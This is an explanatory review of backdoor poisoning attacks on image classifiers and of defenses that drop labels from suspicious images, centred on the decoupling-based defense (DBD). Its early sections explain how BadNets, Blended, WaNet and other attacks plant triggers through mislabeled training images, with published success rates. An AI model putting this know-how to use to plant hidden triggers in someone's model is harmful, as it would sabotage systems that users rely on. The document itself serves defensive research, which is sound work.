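# Training on poisoned image data by treating suspicious images as unlabeled

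## How mislabeled training images plant a backdoor

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "truck" or "bird". A training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights until its answers agree with the labels on a set of training pictures. Accurate classifiers need tens of thousands of labeled pictures or more. Few users can photograph and label that many themselves, so most download or buy collections that strangers have handled.

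A malicious stranger can use mislabeled training images to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain mark, the trigger, appears in a picture. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard example. The researchers trained a detector of US traffic signs on data in which some stop signs had a small yellow square and the label "speed limit". The detector classified 90.3 percent of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector reported a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3 percent, against 90.0 percent for a detector without the backdoor, so a user who checked it on ordinary pictures would notice nothing wrong.

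### What the attacker and the defender control

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who outsources all of the training to a dishonest contractor. Defenses that work on the training data assume a weaker attacker. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) assume the attacker can change the training set in any way but cannot change the model's architecture, the loss function or any other part of the training. The defender controls the training but does not know which images are poisoned. Their defense needs no images known to be clean, while the one Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) propose in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* starts with ten clean images per class.

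An attacker with access to the data alone can still plant a backdoor. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on a face recognition system with about 600,000 training pictures of 1,283 people. The attacker knew neither the model nor the other training pictures. Around 50 poisoned pictures were enough for the trigger to work more than 90 percent of the time. Those 50 are a tiny share of the whole collection, but the average person had only some 470 pictures, so 50 more would make up roughly a tenth of the pictures under the victim's name.

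Huang and colleagues describe the poisoned dataset formally. Let $D = \{(x_i, y_i)\}$ be a clean training set of $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The attacker chooses a target label $y_t$ and a function $G$ that adds the trigger to an image. For some of the images, the attacker replaces the pair $(x, y)$ with $(G(x), y_t)$. If $D_m$ is the set of altered pairs and $D_b$ the set of untouched ones, the user receives

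$$D_p = D_m \cup D_b, \qquad \gamma = |D_m| / |D|,$$

where $\gamma$ is the poisoning rate. A rate of 5 percent in a set of 50,000 images means 2,500 bad ones.

The false label is the main reason the model learns the backdoor. Training adjusts the model to fit the labels it is given. If an attacker puts a small patch in the corner of truck pictures and labels them "cat", nothing about the trucks supports that label. The patch appears in all of these pictures, so the easiest way for the model to fit them is to associate the patch with "cat". In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested the attack without false labels by putting the patch only on images that already belonged to the target class. Even with 25 percent poisoning, the attack exceeded 50 percent success for only one choice of target class. The model could recognize those images from their ordinary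 content, so relying on the patch did little to improve the fit.

False labels can also help defenders find poisoned images. In another test, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute the loss of 50,000 training images, 100 of which were poisoned. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random sample of 300 would include fewer than one on average. This crude method still missed about 80 poisoned images.

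A dirty-label (or poison-label) attack adds a trigger to images from outside the target class and relabels them as members of it. In a clean-label attack, the triggered images come from the target class and keep their correct labels.

### The attacks that recur in the results

BadNets, named after the 2017 paper, is the simplest dirty-label attack. It stamps a fixed patch on an image and changes the image's label. Huang and colleagues used a 2-by-2-pixel square on small images and a 32-by-32-pixel Apple logo on larger ones.

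The Blended attack of Chen and colleagues also changes labels, but its trigger is a faint overlay on the whole image. Blending a pattern $k$, often a Hello Kitty cartoon, into an image $x$ gives $G(x) = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. Huang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, so the original image has 90% of the weight at every pixel.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps images rather than adding anything to them. It shifts a coarse grid of points by small random amounts, interpolates between them to make a smooth warp, and applies that same warp to every poisoned image, with the label changed. People who tried to tell altered images from genuine ones were wrong 28 percent of the time with WaNet, and less than 8 percent of the time with each of four earlier triggers. The method also has a "noise mode", in which some training images receive a different random warp and keep their true labels. This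 forces the model to learn one particular warp rather than warping in general.

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) describes an attack in which a second neural network generates a different trigger for each image. The attacker changes the labels of training images that carry their own trigger but keeps the true labels of some that carry another image's trigger, so that each trigger works only on the image it was made for. On a set of small photographs, the attack succeeded 99.32 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped triggers between images, the classifier still gave the correct class for 88.16 percent.

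The Refool attack imitates the reflections seen in photographs taken through glass. In *Reflection Backdoor*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) took reflections from a public image collection and added them only to images of the target class, without changing their labels. They altered less than 3.27 percent of the training data and reached success rates of at least 75.16 percent across five datasets.

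Turner and colleagues developed the label-consistent attack in response to their own negative result. The attack makes images of the target class hard for a model to recognize, either by mixing in features of another class with a generative model or by adding small perturbations that raise the loss of a separately trained classifier. It then adds the patch. A person still sees, for example, a correctly labeled bird, but the patch is now easier for the model to learn than the bird.

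*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defenses, lists Refool among the attacks that preserve labels, as the original Refool paper does. Gao and colleagues, however, reserve the term "clean-label" for the label-consistent attack and poison 5 percent of the data for Refool, the same rate they use for the dirty-label attacks. A good score against Refool is therefore uncertain evidence that a defense works against clean-label poisoning.

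Nguyen and Tran also assume, for both WaNet and the input-aware attack, that the attacker fully controls training and delivers a finished model. They set aside defenses that act during training, because the victim never trains anything. Researchers who study such defenses must first convert these attacks into plain data poisoning. Huang and colleagues observed that WaNet modifies only the training images and leaves the rest of the procedure standard, so they rebuilt it as a poisoned dataset. The original settings worked on small images. On larger ones, the original four-by-four grid gave a success rate of only 6.87 percent, even at double strength, and they had to use a much finer grid. They also dropped the noise mode, which had cut success from 96.22 to 31.72 percent. The input-aware attack is harder to convert because its trigger network and the classifier normally train together. Under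 Gao and colleagues' threat model, the attacker supplies ready-made poisoned images, so the trigger network must be complete before the defender's training begins. The converted attacks may well be weaker than the originals.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) still includes BadNets, Blended, WaNet, the input-aware attack and the label-consistent attack among its eleven tests. It adds "clean-image" attacks, in which the attacker changes only the labels.

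### How researchers score a defense

Four measures cover nearly all the results. Write $f$ for the trained model and draw test images $x$ with true labels $y$. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly:

$$\text{CA} = \Pr[f(x) = y].$$

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target label:

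$$\text{ASR} = \Pr[f(G(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t].$$

The condition $y \neq y_t$ excludes images that already belong to the target class. Without it, a perfect model that ignored the trigger would have an attack success rate of 10 percent on ten classes of equal size, because it would correctly assign the target label to images of that class. Ordinary mistakes still raise the rate. A model that is right 94 percent of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes will send about 0.7 percent of images to the target label even with no backdoor, so differences between attack success rates below 1 percent mean little.

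A low attack success rate does not show that the model gets triggered images right. It may call the truck with the patch a ship. Robust accuracy, which Wu and colleagues report in their benchmark, is the share of triggered images that receive their true class:

$$\text{RA} = \Pr[f(G(x)) = y \mid y \neq y_t].$$

The attack success rate and robust accuracy cannot add up to more than 100 percent. If the attack success rate is 5 percent, robust accuracy can be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent.

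The defense effectiveness rating (DER) combines the fall in attack success with the cost in clean accuracy. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, introduced it, and Wu and colleagues give the formula:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{CA}}) + 1}{2},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the value without the defense minus the value with it. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a model with a Blended backdoor had a clean accuracy of 93.44 percent and an attack success rate of 97.71 percent. After their repair method the figures were 92.44 and 4.91 percent. Attack success fell by 0.9280 and clean accuracy by 0.0100, which gives (0.9280 − 0.0100 + 1) / 2 = 0.959.

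A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5, so ratings in the 0.50s indicate near-total failure. The rating also gives too little weight to lost accuracy. A defense that reduced attack success from 100 percent to zero but lowered clean accuracy by 40 points would still score 0.80, even though few people would want the resulting classifier. Attack success and clean accuracy are more informative than the rating alone.

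### The datasets

Most experiments use a few public image collections. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, so researchers usually use a subset to save computation. The sizes below come from Huang and colleagues for the ImageNet subset and from Wu and colleagues for the rest.

| Dataset | Classes | Image size (pixels) | Training images | Test images |
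|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 32 × 32 | 39,209 | 12,630 |
| ImageNet subset | 30 | 224 × 224 | 38,939 | 1,500 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 64 × 64 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Huang et al. and Gao et al. both poison 5 percent of the training set in dirty-label attacks. In the label-consistent attack, they poison 25 percent of the target class, which on CIFAR-10 is 1,250 images, or 2.5 percent of the training set.

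### Delete the images, keep them, or drop their labels

Suppose a defender has ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by suspicion and trusts only the less suspicious half. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, 2,500 of the 50,000 images are poisoned. Deleting the suspicious half would discard 25,000 images, at least 22,500 of them clean, and a classifier trained on half the data is usually less accurate. Keeping that half with its labels would leave most or all of the poisoned images in the training set. Some defenses go further than deletion and train the model to unlearn the suspicious images, but Gao and colleagues object that this can also destroy useful features and lower clean accuracy.

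In a dirty-label attack, the picture itself remains largely good. A truck with a patch in the corner is still a picture of a truck. The defender can therefore also strip the labels from the suspicious pool and train on its pictures together with the labeled images of the trusted pool. This is semi-supervised learning. In methods such as MixMatch, the model predicts a label for each unlabeled picture (a pseudo-label) and then trains on that prediction. If it predicts "truck" for the truck with the patch, the poisoned image now trains the model to ignore the patch.

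The model's guess can also be wrong. If enough poisoned images end up in the trusted pool with their labels intact, the model will learn the backdoor from them, guess "cat" for the patched truck, and strengthen the backdoor with every unlabeled image that carries the trigger. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the purity of the trusted pool as critical. Clean-label poison is difficult for a different reason, which is that its labels are already correct. If the defender removes the label "bird" from a patched bird, the model may guess "bird" again.

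## Learning when some labels are wrong or missing, 2019 to 2021

A defender who removes the labels from suspicious images needs a way to decide which labels to distrust and a way to train on images without labels. By 2021 researchers had published methods for both. Most addressed two problems unrelated to attacks, that labels cost money and that cheap labels taken from search engines or social media tags are often wrong.

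### MixMatch guesses the missing labels

*MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) combined several earlier ideas about semi-supervised learning in one procedure. The procedure prepares equally large batches of labeled and unlabeled images for training.

MixMatch first alters the images with random flips and crops that leave the content recognizable, making one copy of each labeled image and two of each unlabeled image. The model predicts class probabilities for both copies of an unlabeled image, and MixMatch averages them. For example, if the classes are truck, ship and bird, and the model predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for one copy and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for the other, the average is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Both copies then receive the same guess as their training target, which pushes the model toward making the same prediction for an image however it is cropped.

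Before using the guess, MixMatch sharpens it. For a guess $p$ over $L$ classes and a "temperature" $T$,

$$\text{Sharpen}(p, T)_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 0.5$, the value Berthelot and colleagues used in all their experiments, sharpening squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The squares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which sum to 0.46, so the guess becomes about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). Sharpening makes the model more confident about unlabeled images, on the assumption that a boundary between two classes should not run through a dense group of similar pictures. It raises the probability of whichever class the model already rates most likely, even if that class is wrong.

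The next step, MixUp, blends pairs of images together with their labels. MixMatch pools the labeled and unlabeled images, shuffles them, and pairs each image $x_1$ with a random partner $x_2$:

$$x' = \lambda' x_1 + (1-\lambda')x_2, \qquad p' = \lambda' p_1 + (1-\lambda')p_2.$$

The weight $\lambda'$ is random but never below 0.5, so the first image always makes up at least half of the blend. With $\lambda' = 0.9$, blending the unlabeled truck above with a labeled bird gives a picture that is 90% truck and 10% bird, with the target (0.70, 0.18, 0.12). Training on blends discourages the model from memorizing individual pictures.

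The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, has one part for each kind of image. Write $X'$ for the blends that started from a labeled image, $U'$ for those that started from an unlabeled one, and $\hat{p}(x)$ for the model's predicted probabilities. Then

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{(x,p) \in X'} H(p, \hat{p}(x)) \;+\; \lambda_U \, \frac{1}{L|U'|}\sum_{(u,q) \in U'} \lVert q - \hat{p}(u) \rVert^2 .$$

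$H$ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which grows without limit as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches zero. The unlabeled part uses squared error, which has an upper bound, so a badly wrong guess can add only a limited amount to the loss. The weight $\lambda_U$ rises gradually over the first 16,000 training steps, while the guesses are still poor. Berthelot and colleagues set its final value to 75 on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both used a more cautious value of 15 in their backdoor defenses.

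With labels for only 250 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, MixMatch reached an error rate of 11.08 percent, while the next-best method had 36.03 percent. With 4,000 labels the error was 6.24 percent, compared with 4.17 percent for the same model trained on all 50,000 labels. A defender who trusts half of CIFAR-10 keeps 25,000 labels, so dropping the rest should reduce accuracy only slightly. The defender would probably do somewhat worse than these figures suggest, because the labeled images in these experiments were a random sample with correct labels, while a defender who trusts the images that the model fits best will keep mostly easy ones.

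According to the survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), FixMatch, a simpler successor to MixMatch, performs better. FixMatch predicts a label from a lightly altered copy of an image and trains the model to give the same label to a heavily altered copy.

### Symmetric cross-entropy limits the pull of a bad label

MixMatch assumes that the labels it is given are correct. In *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) studied training when many labels are wrong. They replaced 40 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels with random wrong ones and trained a classifier with ordinary cross-entropy. The classifier began to fit the false labels in the easy classes but still had not learned the hard classes properly. Accuracy was above 90 percent on one class and about 60 percent on another.

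Cross-entropy treats the given label as the truth and penalizes the model for disagreeing. If the label may be wrong, the model's prediction also carries some information about the true class. Wang and colleagues therefore added a term with the two roles exchanged. Let $q$ be the given label, written as a probability of 1 for one class and 0 for the others, and $p$ the prediction. Their loss is

$$\ell = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{CE}} + \beta\,\ell_{\text{RCE}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k, \qquad \ell_{\text{RCE}} = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k .$$

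The reverse term contains $\log 0$, which is infinite, so they replace it with a negative constant $A$. If $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the labeled class, the two terms reduce to

$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y, \qquad \ell_{\text{RCE}} = -A(1 - p_y).$$

For CIFAR-10 they chose $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 1$ and $A = -4$, which gives these values:

| Probability of the given label | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | Weighted sum |
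|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (well fitted) | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.00 | 2.07 |
| 0.01 (badly fitted) | 4.61 | 3.96 | 4.42 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 4.00 | 4.92 |

Between the last two rows, cross-entropy doubles while the reverse term barely changes, because it cannot exceed 4. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for the labeled class matters more for training, because it determines how strongly each image affects the model. For cross-entropy the size of the slope is $1 - p_y$, which is largest for the labels that the model fits worst. For the reverse term it is $4p_y(1-p_y)$, which is largest at $p_y = 0.5$ and close to zero for a label that the model finds very unlikely. With the weights above, the slope of the combined loss is about an eighth as large at $p_y = 0.01$ as at 0.5, whereas under plain cross-entropy it would be twice as large.

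In tests with 60 percent random labels, cross-entropy alone fitted the false labels, while the reverse term alone did not overfit but learned more slowly. Combining the two gave 80.07 percent accuracy, compared with 66.62 percent for cross-entropy alone. On clean labels, the combination and cross-entropy did equally well.

Wang and colleagues also proved that the reverse term tolerates random label noise. For any prediction, the reverse losses for all $K$ possible labels add up to the same constant, $-A(K-1)$. Random relabeling at a rate $\eta$ therefore changes the expected loss $R$ of every classifier in the same way:

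$$R^{\eta} = R\left(1 - \frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right) - A\eta .$$

As long as the factor in parentheses is positive, which for ten classes means a noise rate below 90 percent, the best classifier on the noisy data is also the best on clean data. They extend the result, under stricter conditions, to noise that depends on the class. Neither version covers backdoors, because both assume that nothing in the image shows which labels are false, and a trigger does show this. A model that learns to recognize the trigger can fit both the clean and the poisoned labels.

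Huang and colleagues used symmetric cross-entropy to separate poisoned images from clean ones. On a CIFAR-10 set with 20 percent BadNets poisoning, they plotted the losses on a scale from 0 to 1 and found a much wider gap with symmetric cross-entropy than with ordinary cross-entropy. Some of that gap comes from the scaling. Suppose the probability of the given label, $p_y$, is 0.0001 for the worst-fitted image and 0.1 for a poisoned image. The poisoned image's scaled loss is then 0.25 with cross-entropy and 0.78 with the symmetric loss, although the model's prediction is the same. Both losses fall steadily as $p_y$ rises, so for a given model they rank the images in the same order. Switching losses therefore doesn't help a defense that treats the half with the lowest loss as clean, unless it also trains with the symmetric loss, as Huang and colleagues do at one stage. They found that two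 other noise-robust losses worked about as well.

### DivideMix drops the doubtful labels

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) sorts a dataset by loss and discards the doubtful labels but keeps the images. It addresses accidental labeling errors. The method relies on earlier findings that a neural network learns correctly labeled images first and memorizes wrong labels later, so a low loss early in training suggests that a label is correct.

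DivideMix trains two networks at once. Both first warm up on all the labels, for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10. Before each later epoch, the method computes every image's loss and fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses, one for the low-loss group and one for the high-loss group. Each image gets a probability $w$ of belonging to the low-loss group. Images with $w$ of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the others become unlabeled. The number of trusted images can therefore change with the data, while Huang and colleagues fix it at half the dataset.

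A network that sorts its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. Once a mislabeled image enters the trusted pool, training lowers its loss, which makes it look even more trustworthy. To counter this, each of two networks trains on the split made by the other. They start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so they tend to make different errors.

The training itself is a modified MixMatch. For unlabeled images, the guess averages the predictions of both networks. For trusted images, DivideMix mixes the given label $y$ with the network's own prediction $p$:

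$$\bar{y} = w\,y + (1-w)\,p .$$

Suppose an image is labeled "cat" with $w = 0.7$, and the network predicts "dog" with probability 0.9 and "cat" with probability 0.1. The new target is then 0.73 cat and 0.27 dog. Sharpening raises the share of "cat" to 0.88.

The sorting works less well when the errors follow a pattern. If many deer are labeled "horse", the network fits these false labels during the warm-up, nearly all losses fall close to zero, and the two bell curves no longer separate. Li, Socher and Hoi dealt with this by penalizing very confident predictions during the warm-up. Backdoor poisoning follows a far more regular pattern than this kind of mislabeling.

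DivideMix closely resembles the later backdoor defenses, but there is no sign that it inspired them. Huang et al. and Gao et al. both credit MixMatch and symmetric cross-entropy, and neither cites DivideMix. Huang et al. wrote that nobody had yet worked out how to use semi-supervised learning against backdoors.

### Anti-backdoor learning finds poison by its low loss

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10 percent of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images during ordinary training. With every attack, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, it was almost zero on the poisoned images after two epochs. With BadNets, the loss on the poisoned images fell faster as the poisoning rate rose from 1 to 5 and then to 10 percent.

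The trigger is easier to learn than the ordinary content of the images. Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn would weaken the attack or require more poisoned images.

Simply picking out the images with the lowest loss does not work well, because many clean images soon have a low loss too. After 20 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, only 26 percent of the 500 lowest-loss images were poisoned. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) therefore changes the loss in the early epochs to

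$$\text{sign}(\ell - c)\cdot \ell, \qquad c = 0.5 .$$

While an image's loss $\ell$ is above 0.5, training reduces it as usual. Below 0.5, training flips the sign of the loss, which pushes it back up. Clean images end up with losses near 0.5, but poisoned images are so easy to fit that their loss stays low. With this change, the 500 lowest-loss images were all poisoned, and precision was also 100 percent on GTSRB and an ImageNet subset.

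ABL isolates this lowest 1 percent after epoch 20. Next it trains for 60 epochs on the full dataset to recover accuracy, so at this point the model still has the backdoor. In the last 20 epochs it continues to reduce the loss on the remaining images but increases the loss on the isolated ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{remaining}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{isolated}}[\ell].$$

This trains the model to stop giving the target label to images with the trigger. The isolated set contains only a tenth of the poisoned images, but BadNets gives every poisoned image the same patch and label, so unlearning the connection on those 500 images also weakens it for the other 4,500.

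Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL cut the average attack success rate from 97.73 to 7.69 percent. The rate fell to 3.04 percent for BadNets, but only to 16.23 percent for Blended and 18.46 percent for the input-aware attack. Li and colleagues suspect that faint overlays are harder to isolate because clean photographs can contain similar patterns. Average clean accuracy was 84.76 percent with ABL and 83.55 percent for the undefended models. ABL used random crops and flips for part of its training and the undefended models used none, so this difference is not evidence that ABL improves accuracy.

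One side experiment in the ABL paper bears directly on dropping labels. The researchers isolated the 20 percent of images with the lowest loss, trained a new model on the rest, used it to relabel the isolated images, and then trained on everything. This reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack from 100 to 21.26 percent. When they isolated only 1 percent, the success rate stayed at 100 percent, because nine tenths of the poisoned images kept their false labels. A defense that only removes labels has to catch nearly all of the poisoned images, whereas ABL can work with a small sample of them.

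### Why poisoned images can have low or high loss

DivideMix treats images with low loss as correctly labeled, while ABL treats the images with the lowest loss as poisoned. Both methods train on the given labels from the start, but they target different kinds of false label. Random errors share no pattern, so the network has to memorize them one at a time, which happens late in training. The trigger makes poisoned labels predictable, so the network learns them early. If a dataset contained a strong backdoor, DivideMix would probably treat the poisoned images as correctly labeled.

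The loss on a poisoned image also depends on how the model learned its features, the internal measurements it uses to classify images. In ordinary training, the labels shape these features. In the earlier example of a truck with a patch and the false label "cat", the model learns to detect the patch and gives "cat" a probability of perhaps 0.99, so the cross-entropy is about 0.01.

A model can instead learn its features without labels, by learning to recognize altered copies of the same picture. This training doesn't connect the patch with cats, and the heavy cropping, recoloring and blurring often damage the patch. When Huang and colleagues plotted such features for CIFAR-10, poisoned images lay near images of their true class, whereas after ordinary training they had formed their own cluster. The defender can then freeze these features and train only a simple final layer on the given labels.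 Because thousands of similar trucks are labeled "truck" and a few are labeled "cat", that layer might give "cat" a probability of only 0.02 for the patched truck. The resulting cross-entropy loss of 3.9 is high enough to make the poisoned image stand out.

After ordinary training, a defender who splits the images by loss therefore has to distrust those with the lowest loss, because the poison is among them. On features learned without labels, the split has to be reversed, because the images with the lowest loss are mostly clean and can form the trusted pool. The low-loss images are also the ones to trust when the classifier was trained only on clean images, as in the test by Turner and colleagues.

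Gao and colleagues trained a model by semi-supervised learning, starting from a few clean images, and found that images poisoned with BadNets had a high loss. They then trained a copy of the model for one epoch on the whole dataset with all the given labels. The losses of the poisoned images dropped to about zero, while those of hard clean images, which had been just as high, fell much more slowly. Because the high loss on poisoned images disappears so easily, a defender who wants to sort by it must keep the model from training on the false labels for long.

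The argument also holds only if the label is false. When a picture of a bird with a patch added keeps the label "bird", there is no obvious reason for its loss to be high if the features were learned without labels. Huang and colleagues suggest that the label-consistent attack is an exception, because the perturbations that make the bird hard for the model to recognize also make the picture resemble other classes.

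## The decoupling-based defense, 2022

In 2022, at the machine learning conference ICLR, Huang and colleagues presented a defense that learns features without labels and then keeps the labels of only the images with the lowest loss. An image classifier consists of a large backbone, which turns a picture into features, and a small classifier layer, which turns those features into class probabilities. Ordinary training fits both to the given labels at once. Huang and colleagues named their method the decoupling-based defense (DBD) because it trains the backbone first and uses the labels only afterward.

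### Labels pull poisoned images into a cluster

The idea came from the feature plots mentioned earlier, in which poisoned images formed their own cluster after training with labels but lay near their true class after training without them. Huang and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10 with both BadNets and the label-consistent attack. They trained for 200 epochs with labels and 1,000 without, then plotted the features using t-SNE, which reduces many measurements to a two-dimensional map designed to keep similar images close together.

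A t-SNE map distorts distances, so it is weak evidence of how near the poisoned images are to their true class. Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022) counted neighbors in the feature space instead, in *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning*. They stamped a small noise patch on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, changed their labels, and trained a network on the whole set without labels. They then compared each image's given label with the most common label among its 2,500 nearest neighbors. The two differed for 96.8 percent of the poisoned images and 11 percent of the clean ones.

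The same researchers use a simple linear classifier to explain why training with labels gives the trigger so much weight. Suppose the classifier computes a score $w_s \cdot x$ for each class $s$, and training continues until the labeled class beats every other class by at least a margin $m$. Take a truck picture $x$ that the classifier gets right, and the same picture with a trigger $\Delta$ added and the label "cat". The two conditions are

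$$(w_{\text{truck}} - w_{\text{cat}})\cdot x \ge m, \qquad (w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{truck}})\cdot (x+\Delta) \ge m .$$

Adding them cancels the truck and leaves

$$(w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{truck}})\cdot \Delta \ge 2m .$$

The trigger must outweigh everything in the picture that points to "truck" by at least the margin. If the truck's own features favor "truck" by $5m$, the trigger must favor "cat" by at least $6m$. Wang and colleagues say only that this "loosely suggests" what happens in a deep network, which is not linear. The linear case does show the effect of the false label, though. Without that label, the second condition would not exist, and nothing would force the classifier to give a small patch a large weight.

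### SimCLR learns features by matching altered copies

To train the backbone without labels, DBD uses SimCLR, a method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced for general use. For each of the $N$ pictures in a batch, SimCLR makes two altered copies by cropping at random, distorting the colors and blurring. The backbone turns every copy into features, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns the features into a vector $z$. If copies $i$ and $j$ come from the same picture, the loss for the pair is

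$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/t)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/t)},$$

where the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch. Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, and the temperature $t$ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is small when $z_i$ is much closer to its partner than to the copies of other pictures. With batches of 512 pictures, the size Huang and colleagues used, the network has to find each partner among 1,023 candidates. After training, SimCLR discards the projection head and keeps the backbone.

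SimCLR already needs the heavy alterations that damage the trigger, so a defender loses little by using them. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops from the same photograph usually have similar colors, so a network can match them without learning what they show. When they made the color distortion eight times stronger and added blur, the ImageNet accuracy of a classifier built on SimCLR features rose from 59.6 to 64.5 percent. The same change lowered an ordinary supervised network's accuracy from 77.0 to 75.4 percent.

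Detecting a trigger can still lower the network's training loss somewhat. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, a batch of 512 pictures contains about 26 poisoned ones. If the trigger survives in both copies of a picture, detecting it narrows the search for the matching copy from 1,023 candidates to about 51. The features can therefore keep traces of the trigger, especially one that covers the whole image, and a classifier layer trained on false labels could learn to use these traces.

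### From features to a finished classifier

DBD begins by running SimCLR on the whole poisoned dataset $D_p$ with all the labels removed. If $w_c$ stands for the weights of the backbone, the objective is

$$w_c^* = \arg\min_{w_c} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_p} \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimCLR}}(x; w_c),$$

in which $y$ plays no part. Huang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs instead of the 1,000 behind their plots. SimCLR costs about four times as much computation as ordinary training, and they wanted a backbone free of the trigger more than the best possible features.

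DBD then freezes the backbone and trains only the classifier layer, with weights $w_f$, on all the images and all the given labels, false ones included:

$$w_f^* = \arg\min_{w_f} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_p} \mathcal{L}_{\text{SCE}}\left(f_{[w_c^*,\, w_f]}(x),\, y\right).$$

The layer is trained for 10 epochs with symmetric cross-entropy loss. Because the features are frozen, it cannot easily fit the label "cat" to a patched truck, so that image's loss stays high.

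Huang and colleagues give two reasons not to stop here and use the result as a classifier. The backbone never adapted to the ten classes, which lowers clean accuracy, and the poisoned images act as outliers that disturb the training of the classifier layer. Gao and colleagues add that training the layer on the whole poisoned dataset could itself plant the backdoor.

DBD therefore ranks all the images by their loss. The half with the lowest loss becomes the trusted pool $D_h$ and keeps its labels. The other half becomes the suspicious pool $\hat{D}_l$, which contains images only. DBD unfreezes the backbone and fine-tunes the whole network on both pools with MixMatch, starting from the weights it has already learned:

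$$\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{MixMatch}}(D_h, \hat{D}_l; w).$$

Fine-tuning lasts 190 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on the ImageNet subset.

### DBD redraws the pools after every epoch

DBD splits the dataset again after every epoch of fine-tuning, although the main text of the paper describes a single split beforehand. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues specify that they rank the images again each time, using symmetric cross-entropy, and select a new half of the dataset to trust. Gao and colleagues accordingly describe the two pools as "dynamically updated". The official code, SCLBD's *DBD*, has one program for SimCLR and another for all later steps, including the initial ranking and fine-tuning.

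Redrawing the trusted pool helps with clean images that were hard for the classifier layer to classify. As the network improves, their losses fall, and they can get their labels back. But redrawing can also let in more poisoned images. If some enter the trusted pool, training on them lowers the loss of other images with the same trigger, and more of those may be added at the next ranking. Wang and colleagues suggest this is probably why DBD failed in their own tests once the number of poisoned images grew large.

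### A clean half is easier to find than the poison

A CIFAR-10 training set with 5 percent poisoning has 2,500 poisoned images and 47,500 clean ones. DBD needs only 25,000 trusted images, just over half of the clean ones, so it can select the easiest and leave all the doubtful cases in the suspicious pool. If the ranking worked perfectly, that pool would contain all 2,500 poisoned images and 22,500 clean ones, so 90 percent of the suspicious images would be harmless. That would be a terrible result for a poison detector, but DBD would lose only 22,500 correct labels, many of which the network can predict again.

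Choosing half the images at random would put about 1,250 poisoned images in the trusted pool. Huang and colleagues counted how many actually ended up there after the classifier layer's training:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Poisoned images in the dataset | Poisoned images among the 25,000 trusted |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2,500 | 8 |
| Blended | 2,500 | 6 |
| WaNet | 2,500 | 38 |
| Label-consistent | 1,250 | 13 |

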